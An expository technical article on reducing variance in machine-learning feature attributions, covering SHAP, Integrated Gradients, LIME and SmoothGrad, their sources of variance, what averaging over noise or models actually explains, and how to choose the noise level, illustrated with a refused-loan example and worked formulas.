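# Smoothing and ensembling feature attributions to reduce explanation variance

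## Feature attributions and the sources of their variance

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, that measures how much each feature mattered to a machine-learning model's output. People use attributions when a model is too complicated to understand by reading it directly. A well-known weakness is that the scores often change when someone reruns the explanation software, slightly changes the input or retrains the model on the same data. Smoothing and ensembling both aim to reduce this variation by averaging many attributions. Smoothing averages over slightly altered copies of the input or the model, while ensembling averages over separately trained models or different attribution methods. The average usually varies less than the individual attributions, but it is harder to say what it describes, because that depends on what caused them to vary.

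### A refused loan

In the United States, a lender who refuses an applicant must disclose the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, adds that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so the reasons for a refusal are easy to find. One method the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal, and the same problem occurs with more elaborate methods. In a neural network, the effect of a long loan may depend on income, savings and everything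 else on the form, so there are no points per factor and attribution methods have to construct them.

In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026), a network trained on German credit records rejects an applicant, Alice, with high confidence. One run of the attribution software ranked her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same network and application ranked three different features highest: savings, checking account status and credit history.

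### Four ways to compute the scores

We write $f$ for the model's output, such as the probability that Alice defaults, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the $d$ features of her application.

The **input gradient** is the simplest attribution. It scores feature $i$ by $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. For images, researchers usually differentiate a class's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, with respect to each pixel, and call the result a saliency map. The calculation involves no random sampling, but it gives a feature a score of zero wherever the function is flat in that feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is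 zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output.

**Integrated Gradients**, their remedy, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (a black image, for instance) to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to this change, $f(x) - f(x')$.

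**SHAP** takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It asks how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins a set $S$ of features already known, and averages the answer over all such sets:

$$\phi_i(f,x) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[f(x_S, Z_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

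Here $Z$ is a row from a background dataset, typically of past applicants, whose values replace Alice's for the features outside $S$. The scores sum to the difference between the model's output for Alice and its average output on the background dataset. With $d$ features, each feature's score depends on $2^{d-1}$ sets, so the software usually samples from them.

**LIME** fits a small linear model that imitates $f$ near $x$ and uses its coefficients as the scores. It fits the model to randomly altered copies of $x$, giving closer copies more weight. A different draw of copies gives somewhat different coefficients.

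These methods can disagree with no randomness anywhere. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule gives each feature half. Sundararajan and his co-authors call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. What the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP do share, so long as the baseline or background stays fixed, is linearity in the model:

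$$\phi(a f_1 + b f_2, x) = a\,\phi(f_1, x) + b\,\phi(f_2, x)$$

### What can vary

At least five things can move Alice's scores.

The difference between her two lists comes from the explainer's own sampling. Hwang and colleagues fixed the trained model and redrew the 100 background rows that SHAP used. On their 45,000-borrower version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top-ranked feature for one neural network differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. More computation reduces this variation. More sophisticated summaries of the background do too, but they can also change the scores. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with 100 cluster centres, run-to-run variation fell sharply. They then compared both methods with SHAP scores computed from the entire training set. For a decision tree, the top three features differed by more than a reference level of random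 reshuffling in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, against 6% with random rows. A different background defines a different Shapley value, so the cluster-centre scores varied less between runs but estimated a different quantity.

Small changes to the input are a separate source of variance. If Alice had asked for slightly less money, the gradient at her new input might be quite different, even if it was computed correctly, because a neural network's gradient can change sharply over short distances.

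Training is another source of variance. Changing the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data, can lead two otherwise identical training runs to learn different functions. So can replacing some of the past borrowers in the training sample with others. The lender could also have chosen a different model class, such as boosted trees instead of a neural network. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, sort such decisions by whether developers make them deliberately, by convention or, as with the seed, arbitrarily.

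To isolate one source of variance, an experimenter has to hold the others fixed. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) reused the same random samples when they computed Shapley values for different models. Two models with identical outputs everywhere would therefore receive identical explanations, so any difference had to come from the models. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's seed in turn. Retraining generally changed the scores more on their two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while rerunning the explainer changed them more on the two with around 45,000. Because the larger source of variance differs between datasets, it is useful to know which source an average has reduced.

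### What averaging removes

Let $A$ be the score of one feature, say Alice's loan duration. It depends on the trained model $f$ and on the explainer's random draws. The law of total variance splits its variance in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid f]\big)$$

The within-model part, $\mathbb{E}_f[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid f)]$, is the scatter between reruns on the same model. The between-model part is the scatter of each model's own long-run mean. Now average $K$ independent reruns on one model:

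$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A) = \tfrac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid f)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid f]\big)$$

Averaging reruns reduces only the within-model part of the variance. Suppose that part is 4 and the between-model part is 6. Averaging a hundred reruns lowers the total from 10 to 6.04, and more reruns can't lower it below 6. The lender has only one model, so it can't observe the between-model part. Its averages of a hundred runs vary with a variance of only about 0.04, so the explanation looks stable, even though a model trained from another seed might put a different reason at the top of the letter.

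The same split applies within training. Retraining with many seeds on one dataset averages away the seed's contribution to the variance but not the sample's, because every model was trained on the same borrowers. Averaging over model classes is harder to do well because nobody draws a model class at random. Someone has to decide how much weight to give trees and networks, and the average depends on that decision.

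Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measured such a split for partial dependence curves, which trace a model's average prediction as one feature changes. These curves summarize a whole dataset rather than explain the prediction for one applicant, but the same algebra applies. For overfitted boosted trees on simulated data, one feature's curve had a variance of 0.0862 across fresh training sets. Only 0.0029 of that came from computing the curve on a finite number of data points, $n$, and this part is proportional to $1/n$. Averaging the curves of five cross-validation models reduced the total variance to 0.0460. Five independent models would have reduced it further, because any two of the cross-validation models shared three quarters of their training data.

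Their decomposition also contains a bias term, the gap between the average curve and the true one. Averaging more attributions does not reduce this bias. If every model makes the same mistake, the mean will contain it too, even when the variance of the mean is very low.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an input $x$, so it estimates a different quantity from the plain gradient at $x$, and that quantity may vary less from model to model. The law implies only that adding more noisy copies cannot reduce the variance below that quantity's variance between models.

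### Equally good models

If one of two models were plainly worse, the lender could discard it along with its explanation. Often neither is. The Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's 1950 film of conflicting testimonies, collects all the models of a given kind that perform well enough. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, write it as

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat L(h) \le \epsilon\}$$

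where $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of candidate models, $\hat L$ the average loss on the data and $\epsilon$ the tolerance, which one can set at a chosen margin above the best loss. Ganesh and colleagues define it more loosely, as models that are indistinguishable on whatever performance measures the developer cares about, so that differences in data preparation and model class count as well.

Explanation multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models yield different attributions for the same input or dataset. It is narrower than variance across training runs, which includes bad models as well as good ones. Hwang and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include reruns on a fixed model. A few retrained networks represent the whole Rashomon set poorly because they show what one training procedure tends to produce. Laberge and colleagues warn that such a sample may understate the real range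 of attributions.

Equally accurate models can give different attributions because accuracy is an average over a dataset, while an attribution depends on the shape of the function around one applicant. Brunet and colleagues point out that models can make the same prediction at a point and still slope in different directions there. In their linear example, the Shapley value of feature $k$ is its weight times its value, $\theta_k x_k$. The stronger the correlation between two features, the wider the range of weights that near-optimal models can have. If savings and checking balances rise and fall together, a model can put its weight on either one with almost no loss of accuracy.

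### Measuring agreement

Attributions are more stable if they change less when something irrelevant, such as the seed, changes. Claims that averaging makes attributions more stable depend on a measure of agreement between two lists of scores.

Spearman correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the scores. It is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones, and it weighs a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as a swap at the top. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores that both lists contain. Some researchers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one list. Two top-3 lists with two features in common have an overlap of 0.67 and a Jaccard index of 0.5. Signed top-$k$ agreement also requires a shared feature to push the prediction in the same direction in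 both lists.

An example from Brunet and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ. Explanation A gives four features the scores 0.4, 0.7, −0.9 and −0.1, and explanation B gives them −0.5, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.3, where positive scores add to the applicant's risk. The Spearman correlation is 0.8, and the top-3 sets are identical, so the overlap is 1. But the first feature raises the risk in A and lowers it in B, so signed agreement is two thirds. For an applicant deciding what to change before applying again, that reversal is the most important part of the comparison.

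Plain distance between the score vectors can hide even more. In the reruns by Hwang and colleagues, the distance exceeded a random reference level in 0% of comparisons (rounded) throughout, while for one type of network the top-3 sets crossed their own reference level in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Tiny changes reorder features that have nearly equal scores.

For saliency maps there is also structural similarity, or SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch. For patches $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$ it is

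$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ to avoid division by zero. The final figure is the mean over patches, and identical maps score 1. Spearman correlation over pixels takes no account of which pixels are neighbours; SSIM does.

None of these measures assesses faithfulness, which is how correctly an attribution describes the model. A procedure that returned the same list for every applicant and every model would score perfectly on all of them.

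### Three things to explain

Faithfulness presupposes an object to be faithful to, and people who ask for an explanation have different objects in mind. Alice wants to know about the one deployed model that refused her, and so does the CFPB when it speaks of factors actually scored. An engineer who must decide whether to trust a training procedure cares about what it tends to produce over many seeds and samples. An economist may have no interest in any particular model and want to learn about the process that produced the data: how savings and loan duration relate to repayment among real borrowers. (Even a perfect answer there would concern prediction. It would not follow that raising someone's savings makes them repay.)

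In the example of the two correlated balances, one seed gives a network that relies on savings, and another gives an equally accurate network that relies on the checking account. Averaging their attributions gives each balance half the credit. If the savings network refused Alice, the average is wrong about her case because it credits the checking account, which that network ignored. As a description of the training procedure, the average is correct in expectation, although neither run splits the credit this way. As a description of the borrowers, it might fairly reflect that the data cannot separate the two balances, or it might be wrong if only one of them has anything to do with repayment. Every method that averages attributions therefore raises the question of whether the average describes the deployed model, the training procedure or the process behind the data.

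## Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input

The simplest way to steady an attribution leaves the model alone and perturbs only the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed this for image classifiers, whose raw gradients tend to highlight scattered pixels that look random to a person. For an image $x$ and the logit $f$ of one class, SmoothGrad works as follows:

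1. Add independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of $f$ at the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this $n$ times and average the gradients pixel by pixel.

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies. Smilkov and his co-authors found that a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest possible pixel values gave clean maps that still followed the shape of the object. They saw little change beyond about 50 copies. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still used 10% noise and 50 copies.

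Averaging was motivated by the conjecture that a network's gradient may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and that these fluctuations may be meaningless. To illustrate this, Smilkov and colleagues moved gradually from an image to a copy that looked identical but had added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and plotted the partial derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives swung widely, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the recommended smoothing noise is ten to twenty times larger and is visible. The demonstration therefore supports averaging over invisible changes better than it supports averaging over the visible noise used in practice.

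The SmoothGrad paper acknowledged that the specks might be real, as it could not determine in advance whether the noise "reflects an underlying truth about how networks perform classification". The evidence for the method was visual. The researchers inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, counting a map as coherent if it highlighted the object and not the background. This criterion favors maps that match what a person would look at, so if a network recognized gazelles partly by the grass behind them, a correct map would score badly.

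### The gradient of a smoothed model

What does the average describe? There is an exact answer. Define the smoothed model as the original model's average output over noise around a point:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\epsilon)] = \int f(x+\epsilon)\,\varphi_\sigma(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. Differentiate with respect to $x$. The density does not involve $x$, so the gradient passes inside the integral and acts on $f$ alone:

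$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x+\epsilon)\,\varphi_\sigma(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)]$$

The right-hand side is the SmoothGrad map in the limit of infinitely many samples. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves the result for functions without jumps or infinitely steep slopes. These include networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, and the boundaries between the pieces have zero volume, so they don't affect the integral.

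SmoothGrad is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $f_\sigma$, not of the deployed model $f$. For Alice, the refused borrower, $f_\sigma$ gives the average score of hypothetical applicants whose features are noisy copies of hers, and the smoothed attribution describes how that average would change if all their features shifted together. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, $f_\sigma$ converges to $f$. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses this convergence to extend a theorem about smooth functions to ReLU networks, by applying it to a smoothed copy arbitrarily close to the network. When the noise is 10% to 20% of the range, $f_\sigma$ is not guaranteed to be close to $f$.

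The identity also depends on keeping the gradients' signs. Smilkov and his co-authors found that absolute values gave clearer attribution maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Taking absolute values after averaging only discards the direction of each effect, but doing so before averaging yields a different quantity because positive and negative gradients can no longer cancel.

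There is a second way to differentiate $f_\sigma$. Write $z = x + \epsilon$, so that $x$ appears in the density instead of in $f$:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)\,dz, \qquad \nabla_x\, \varphi_\sigma(z-x) = \frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\,\varphi_\sigma(z-x)$$

Now the gradient acts on the density, and the result contains no derivative of the model at all:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\, f(x+\epsilon)]$$

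A form of Stein's lemma lets anyone who can query a model estimate the gradient of its smoothed version without access to the weights. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that this estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function but biased for the gradient of the original.

The two forms give different results when $f$ has jumps. A boosted-tree model is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and averaging its gradients over any number of noisy copies gives zero. The function-value form still gives the correct slope of the smoothed function. For a single step from 0 to 1 and noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, that slope is about 4 at the step.

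### The same answer from LIME

LIME, with its local linear fit, looks like a different kind of method. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, showed that a simplified version has the same target as SmoothGrad. Their version, C-LIME, draws copies $a$ from a Gaussian centred on $x$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and fits a linear model to the outputs $f(a)$ by ordinary least squares. With unlimited samples, both methods return

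$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

where the $i$-th entry of the covariance vector is the covariance of feature $i$ with the output. For C-LIME this is the textbook formula for regression slopes. For SmoothGrad it follows from Stein's lemma, which states that $\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. In one dimension, the result is that the average slope of a curve under Gaussian weighting equals the slope of the best straight line through it.

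The theorem allows a different noise level for each feature, which matters when features have different units, such as months and euros in a loan application. It does not cover LIME as people usually run it, because the standard software sorts each feature into bins and uses distance weights and a penalty on complicated explanations, all of which C-LIME omits. Agarwal and colleagues also had to discard categorical features, since you can't meaningfully add Gaussian noise to a value like "no checking account".

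Experiments compared SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small neural networks trained on simulated data, records of Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, and online shopping sessions. The average distance between the two attributions shrank as the number of perturbed copies increased, and the methods had roughly converged by 100 copies. SmoothGrad needed fewer copies to get close to its limit. This is consistent with the theoretical bounds, in which the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the number of features for C-LIME, but only with its logarithm for SmoothGrad.

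### A function with a ripple

A one-feature function makes it possible to check all this by hand:

$$f(x) = x + 0.05\sin(40x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 2\cos(40x)$$

On a plot, $f$ is a straight line with a ripple too small to matter at a glance. Its gradient swings between −1 and 3. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies a wave $\cos(\omega x)$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, so the smoothed gradient is

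$$f_\sigma'(x) = 1 + 2e^{-800\sigma^2}\cos(40x)$$

| Noise $\sigma$ | Range of the smoothed gradient | Typical standard error with 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 3 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.85 to 2.85 | 0.08 |
| 0.025 | −0.21 to 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9993 to 1.0007 | 0.20 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the exponent is −8, and the expected gradient stays within 0.001 of 1 everywhere. An actual SmoothGrad run does not. Each sampled gradient still swings between −1 and 3, with a variance of about 2, so the mean of 50 samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/50} = 0.2$. One run might return 0.8 and the next 1.2. A standard error of 0.01 would take 20,000 samples. The plain gradient, for all its swings from place to place, is at least the same every time someone computes it at the same $x$. SmoothGrad reduces variation between neighbouring inputs and introduces variation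 between reruns. (Reusing one fixed set of noise draws makes the reruns agree, but the error remains.)

Methods with the same expected value can also have different errors. C-LIME fits a line to the values of $f$, where the ripple is only 0.05 high, and its slope has a standard error of about 0.05 with the same 50 samples, a quarter of SmoothGrad's. Agarwal et al. saw the reverse on their networks, which used a smooth activation function, so the gradients may have had much less ripple to average away. The raw function-value form can have a far larger error than either method. At $x = 10$ its standard error is about 14, because it multiplies the noise by the whole output. Subtracting $f(x)$ from each output reduces the error to about 0.2 without changing the expected value.

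### Noise or model behaviour

The ripple is a real feature of the function. Between $x = 0.052$ and $x = 0.105$ the output falls by 0.034, although the smoothed gradient of 1 implies a rise. If $f$ were a credit score and an applicant could change $x$ only a little, advice based on the smoothed attribution would be wrong. For an applicant who could change $x$ by 0.5, the plain gradient would be nearly useless and the smoothed one about right. Each attribution is correct at its own scale, and which scale matters depends on more than mathematics.

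Two papers have proposed sources for the fluctuations in real networks. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, suggested that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs and leave traces in the map. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, attributed the fluctuations to the operations that shrink an image inside a network, especially max-pooling. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient reaches only one position in each window, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. They found a similar build-up of fine-grained detail in an untrained ResNet-50, a common image network, so training cannot be its only source. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the pattern changed markedly.

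Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the fine spatial detail in a gradient helps predict what the model does. A gradient gives a linear forecast of the output after a small change to the image. With the fine detail filtered out, the forecast was almost as accurate as before, while shuffled or blank gradients did clearly worse. This is good evidence that much of the fine detail has little bearing on how the network responds to ordinary perturbations. But it is indirect evidence for SmoothGrad, because their filter blurs the finished map, while SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

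Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take the opposite view, that the grain reflects how the network computes. They trained networks that differed only in their activation function, from the sharp-cornered ReLU to rounded versions of it. Rounder activations gave smoother plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette. On Imagenette, SmoothGrad reduced the average spatial frequency of the maps, their measure of graininess, from 0.390 to 0.286 for a ReLU network, but only from 0.202 to 0.196 for a rounded one, because without the sharp corners there was little left to remove.

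The explanation gap is the change in graininess, used as a measure of how far a smoothed map departs from the model. It is a loose measure because two maps can be equally grainy but highlight different pixels, in which case the gap would be zero.

The two findings are compatible. A ReLU network with max-pooling does respond unevenly to tiny changes in single pixels, so the plain gradient is correct. But part of that unevenness is due to the architecture, and it reveals little about the effect of larger changes. A user who wants to know what the network learned about gazelles therefore has reason to smooth it away, while one looking for tiny changes that flip the network's decision needs the sharp local slopes.

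### Variances, squares and smoothed Integrated Gradients

Once a program has computed 50 gradients, it can summarize them by something other than their mean. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines VarGrad, which scores each feature by the variance of its gradients across the noisy copies. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe another variant, squared SmoothGrad, which squares each gradient before averaging. For a feature whose gradient at a noisy copy is $g$, the three scores obey

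$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}_{\text{squared SmoothGrad}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(g)}_{\text{VarGrad}} + \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[g])^2}_{\text{SmoothGrad, squared}}$$

The names suggest small refinements of one method, but the methods can rank features in opposite orders. Give the straight line and the ripple to separate features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.05\sin(40x_2)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, SmoothGrad scores $x_1$ at 1 and $x_2$ at almost exactly 0, so only $x_1$ appears to matter. VarGrad reverses this with scores of 0 and 2, and Squared SmoothGrad also ranks $x_2$ first, with scores of 1 and 2. Both give high scores to the rapid gradient fluctuations that SmoothGrad was meant to remove. They also lose the sign, so Alice cannot learn from them whether a feature counted for or against her.

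Studies that report using SmoothGrad may have run different formulas, so readers may need to check which one a study used. According to Hooker and colleagues, the code released with SmoothGrad squares the gradients by default, a step the SmoothGrad paper never describes. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) uses the name SmoothGrad Squared for the square of the mean, which ranks features exactly as the absolute SmoothGrad scores do. In the two-feature example, squaring the mean gives 1 and 0.

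In experiments by Hooker et al., VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad produced very similar maps, and both far outperformed plain SmoothGrad. They explain the similarity by noting that, for many images, the mean gradient is tiny compared with the mean squared gradient, so the last term in the identity is negligible. A small mean gradient also makes plain SmoothGrad unreliable, because its sampling variance is $\mathrm{Var}(g)/n$. If the squared mean at a pixel is less than a fiftieth of the variance, the typical error of a 50-sample score is larger than the score itself. Hooker et al. averaged only 15 samples, which makes the threshold a fifteenth.

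The same averaging can be applied to other attribution methods. Smilkov and colleagues applied it to Integrated Gradients and again judged the maps more coherent, but it is less clear which function the averaged scores explain. With a baseline $x'$, the scores for a noisy copy sum to $f(x+\epsilon) - f(x')$, so their averages sum to $f_\sigma(x) - f(x')$, the smoothed model's output at the image minus the original model's output at the baseline. The noise also shrinks along the path from the image to the baseline, where it is zero. Adding the same noise to the baseline as to the image fixes both problems, because every point on the path then moves by $\epsilon$ and the average is exactly the Integrated Gradients attribution of $f_\sigma$.

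### What the mean and the variance capture

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the noisy gradients as Taylor series to see what each summary contains. With one feature, the odd powers of the noise average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\epsilon)] = f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

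$$\mathrm{Var}[f'(x+\epsilon)] = \sigma^2 f''(x)^2 + \dots$$

The mean of the noisy gradients is the plain gradient plus corrections from higher derivatives. Their variance contains only second and higher derivatives, so VarGrad is independent of the gradient in the sense that adding any linear function to the model leaves its scores unchanged. The leading term of the score for feature $i$ is $\sigma^2$ times the sum over $j$ of $(\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j)^2$. VarGrad therefore measures how much a feature's effect depends on its own value and the values of the other features.

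From the first series Seo and colleagues drew a surprising conclusion, that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They had looked for a separate smoothing term and found only the original gradient and the corrections. But the corrections, taken together, are the smoothing. For the ripple at $\sigma = 0.1$, the series multiplies $2\cos(40x)$ by

$$1 - 8 + 32 - 85.3 + 170.7 - \dots = e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$$

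The terms grow beyond 400 before they shrink, and their sum nearly cancels the ripple. SmoothGrad can be read as the gradient plus a few modest corrections only when the noise is small compared with the width of the ripples.

The series are harder to apply to ReLU networks, because every derivative beyond the first is zero on each linear piece. The formulas would then make SmoothGrad equal to the plain gradient and VarGrad equal to zero. Neither is true, because noise moves the copies onto pieces with different slopes. Seo and his co-authors reply that a neural network can approximate any smooth function, but two functions with nearly equal outputs can still have very different derivatives. They also concede that their series take too much computation. *SmoothHess* (2023) avoids the problem by using a second-order version of Stein's lemma to obtain second derivatives of the smoothed model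 from first derivatives of the network. It can therefore measure interactions between features that the network's own second derivatives would miss.

### How much noise to add

The choice of $\sigma$ determines which smoothed model is explained. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the distribution of the perturbations among five choices that define an attribution method, and recommend reporting such choices with every heatmap. The word "local" can mislead because small changes to each pixel add up to a large change in the whole image. Noise of 10% on each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image moves the image about 39 times the full range of a single value, which puts the noisy copies far from the original and from any ordinary photograph.

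Some of them are not even valid images. Adding noise to a nearly white pixel often makes it brighter than white. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, counted such cases on 1,000 ImageNet images with 20% noise and 50 samples. Every image had some, and 12.62% of the sampled pixel values fell outside the valid range. Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own noise level, based on its distance to the nearer end of the range:

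$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(|x_i - x_{\min}|,\ |x_i - x_{\max}|)}{\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{erfinv}\!\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)}$$

Here erfinv is the inverse of the error function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and $c$ is a confidence level. At the recommended $c = 0.95$, the denominator is about 2.24. A mid-grey pixel gets noise of 22% of the range, slightly more than under SmoothGrad, and at most 2.5% of its samples fall outside the range. A pixel a tenth of the way from black to white gets noise of 4.5%, and a pure black or pure white pixel gets none.

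AdaptGrad thus smooths the mid-tones of an image but not its darkest and brightest pixels. Because the noise depends on the image, each map is the gradient of a differently smoothed model, which complicates comparisons between images. Zhou and colleagues report sparser maps than SmoothGrad's in nearly all their tests, but sparseness is not evidence that a map is correct. They acknowledge that their metrics assess explanations only indirectly, that the method may leave more of the original fluctuation, and that $c$ is itself chosen empirically.

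A more theoretical approach treats $\sigma$ as the setting of a filter. Differentiation amplifies fast ripples in a function and noise suppresses them, so a smoothed gradient emphasizes ripples of intermediate width. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) argues on this basis that squared SmoothGrad can give contradictory explanations as $\sigma$ changes. This happens with the two-feature function at $x_2 = \pi/80$, where the ripple is flat and the squared scores without noise are 1 and 0. With $\sigma = 0.1$ they are 1 and 2, so the order of the features reverses even though the model and input are the same.

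One proposed remedy picks the $\sigma$ whose filter best matches the range of ripple widths in the model. Another, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over all noise levels from 0 to 1, which replaces the choice of one $\sigma$ with a choice of how to weight the noise levels. The first remedy relies on a formula in which noise suppresses fast ripples in squared SmoothGrad just as it does in the plain average. That formula fails for the ripple function, where the ripple alone contributes about 2 to the average squared gradient however large $\sigma$ becomes, because squaring makes every swing positive before averaging, so the swings cannot cancel. The filter account is sound for ordinary SmoothGrad, but this way of finding an optimal $\sigma$ for the squared version needs a better justification.

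*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses the model's output to limit the noise. For each image, it searches for the largest $\sigma$ at which the average output over ten noisy copies is still at least 95% of the original output. This $\sigma$ sets the end of a path in a relative of Integrated Gradients, but the rule would also suit SmoothGrad. It adapts to the image, which Smilkov and his co-authors had already thought necessary, and it excludes noise that destroys the prediction. It guarantees less about the attribution. In the ripple example, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ never changes the output by more than about 0.05, but it changes the gradient at $x = 0$ from 3 to 1.

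## What input smoothing gains and what it loses

A SmoothGrad map tends to change more slowly than the plain gradient as the input changes. Two theorems bound how fast it can change, and both bounds tighten as $\sigma$ grows. These bounds apply to the exact gradient of the smoothed model, which a run with 50 noisy copies only approximates.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* assumes that the model's output never exceeds some number $F$ in absolute value. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

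$$\|\nabla f_\sigma(x) - \nabla f_\sigma(x')\| \le \frac{2F}{\sigma^2}\,\|x - x'\|$$

The proof differentiates the smoothed model twice:

$$\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon\epsilon^\top - \sigma^2 I)\, f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

Each of the two terms in the expectation contributes at most $F\sigma^2$, so the gradient can't change faster than $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance, however sharp the corners of $f$ are. A class probability satisfies the assumption with $F = 1$. Logits, which SmoothGrad was designed to explain, usually don't satisfy it, because they can grow without limit as inputs get larger.

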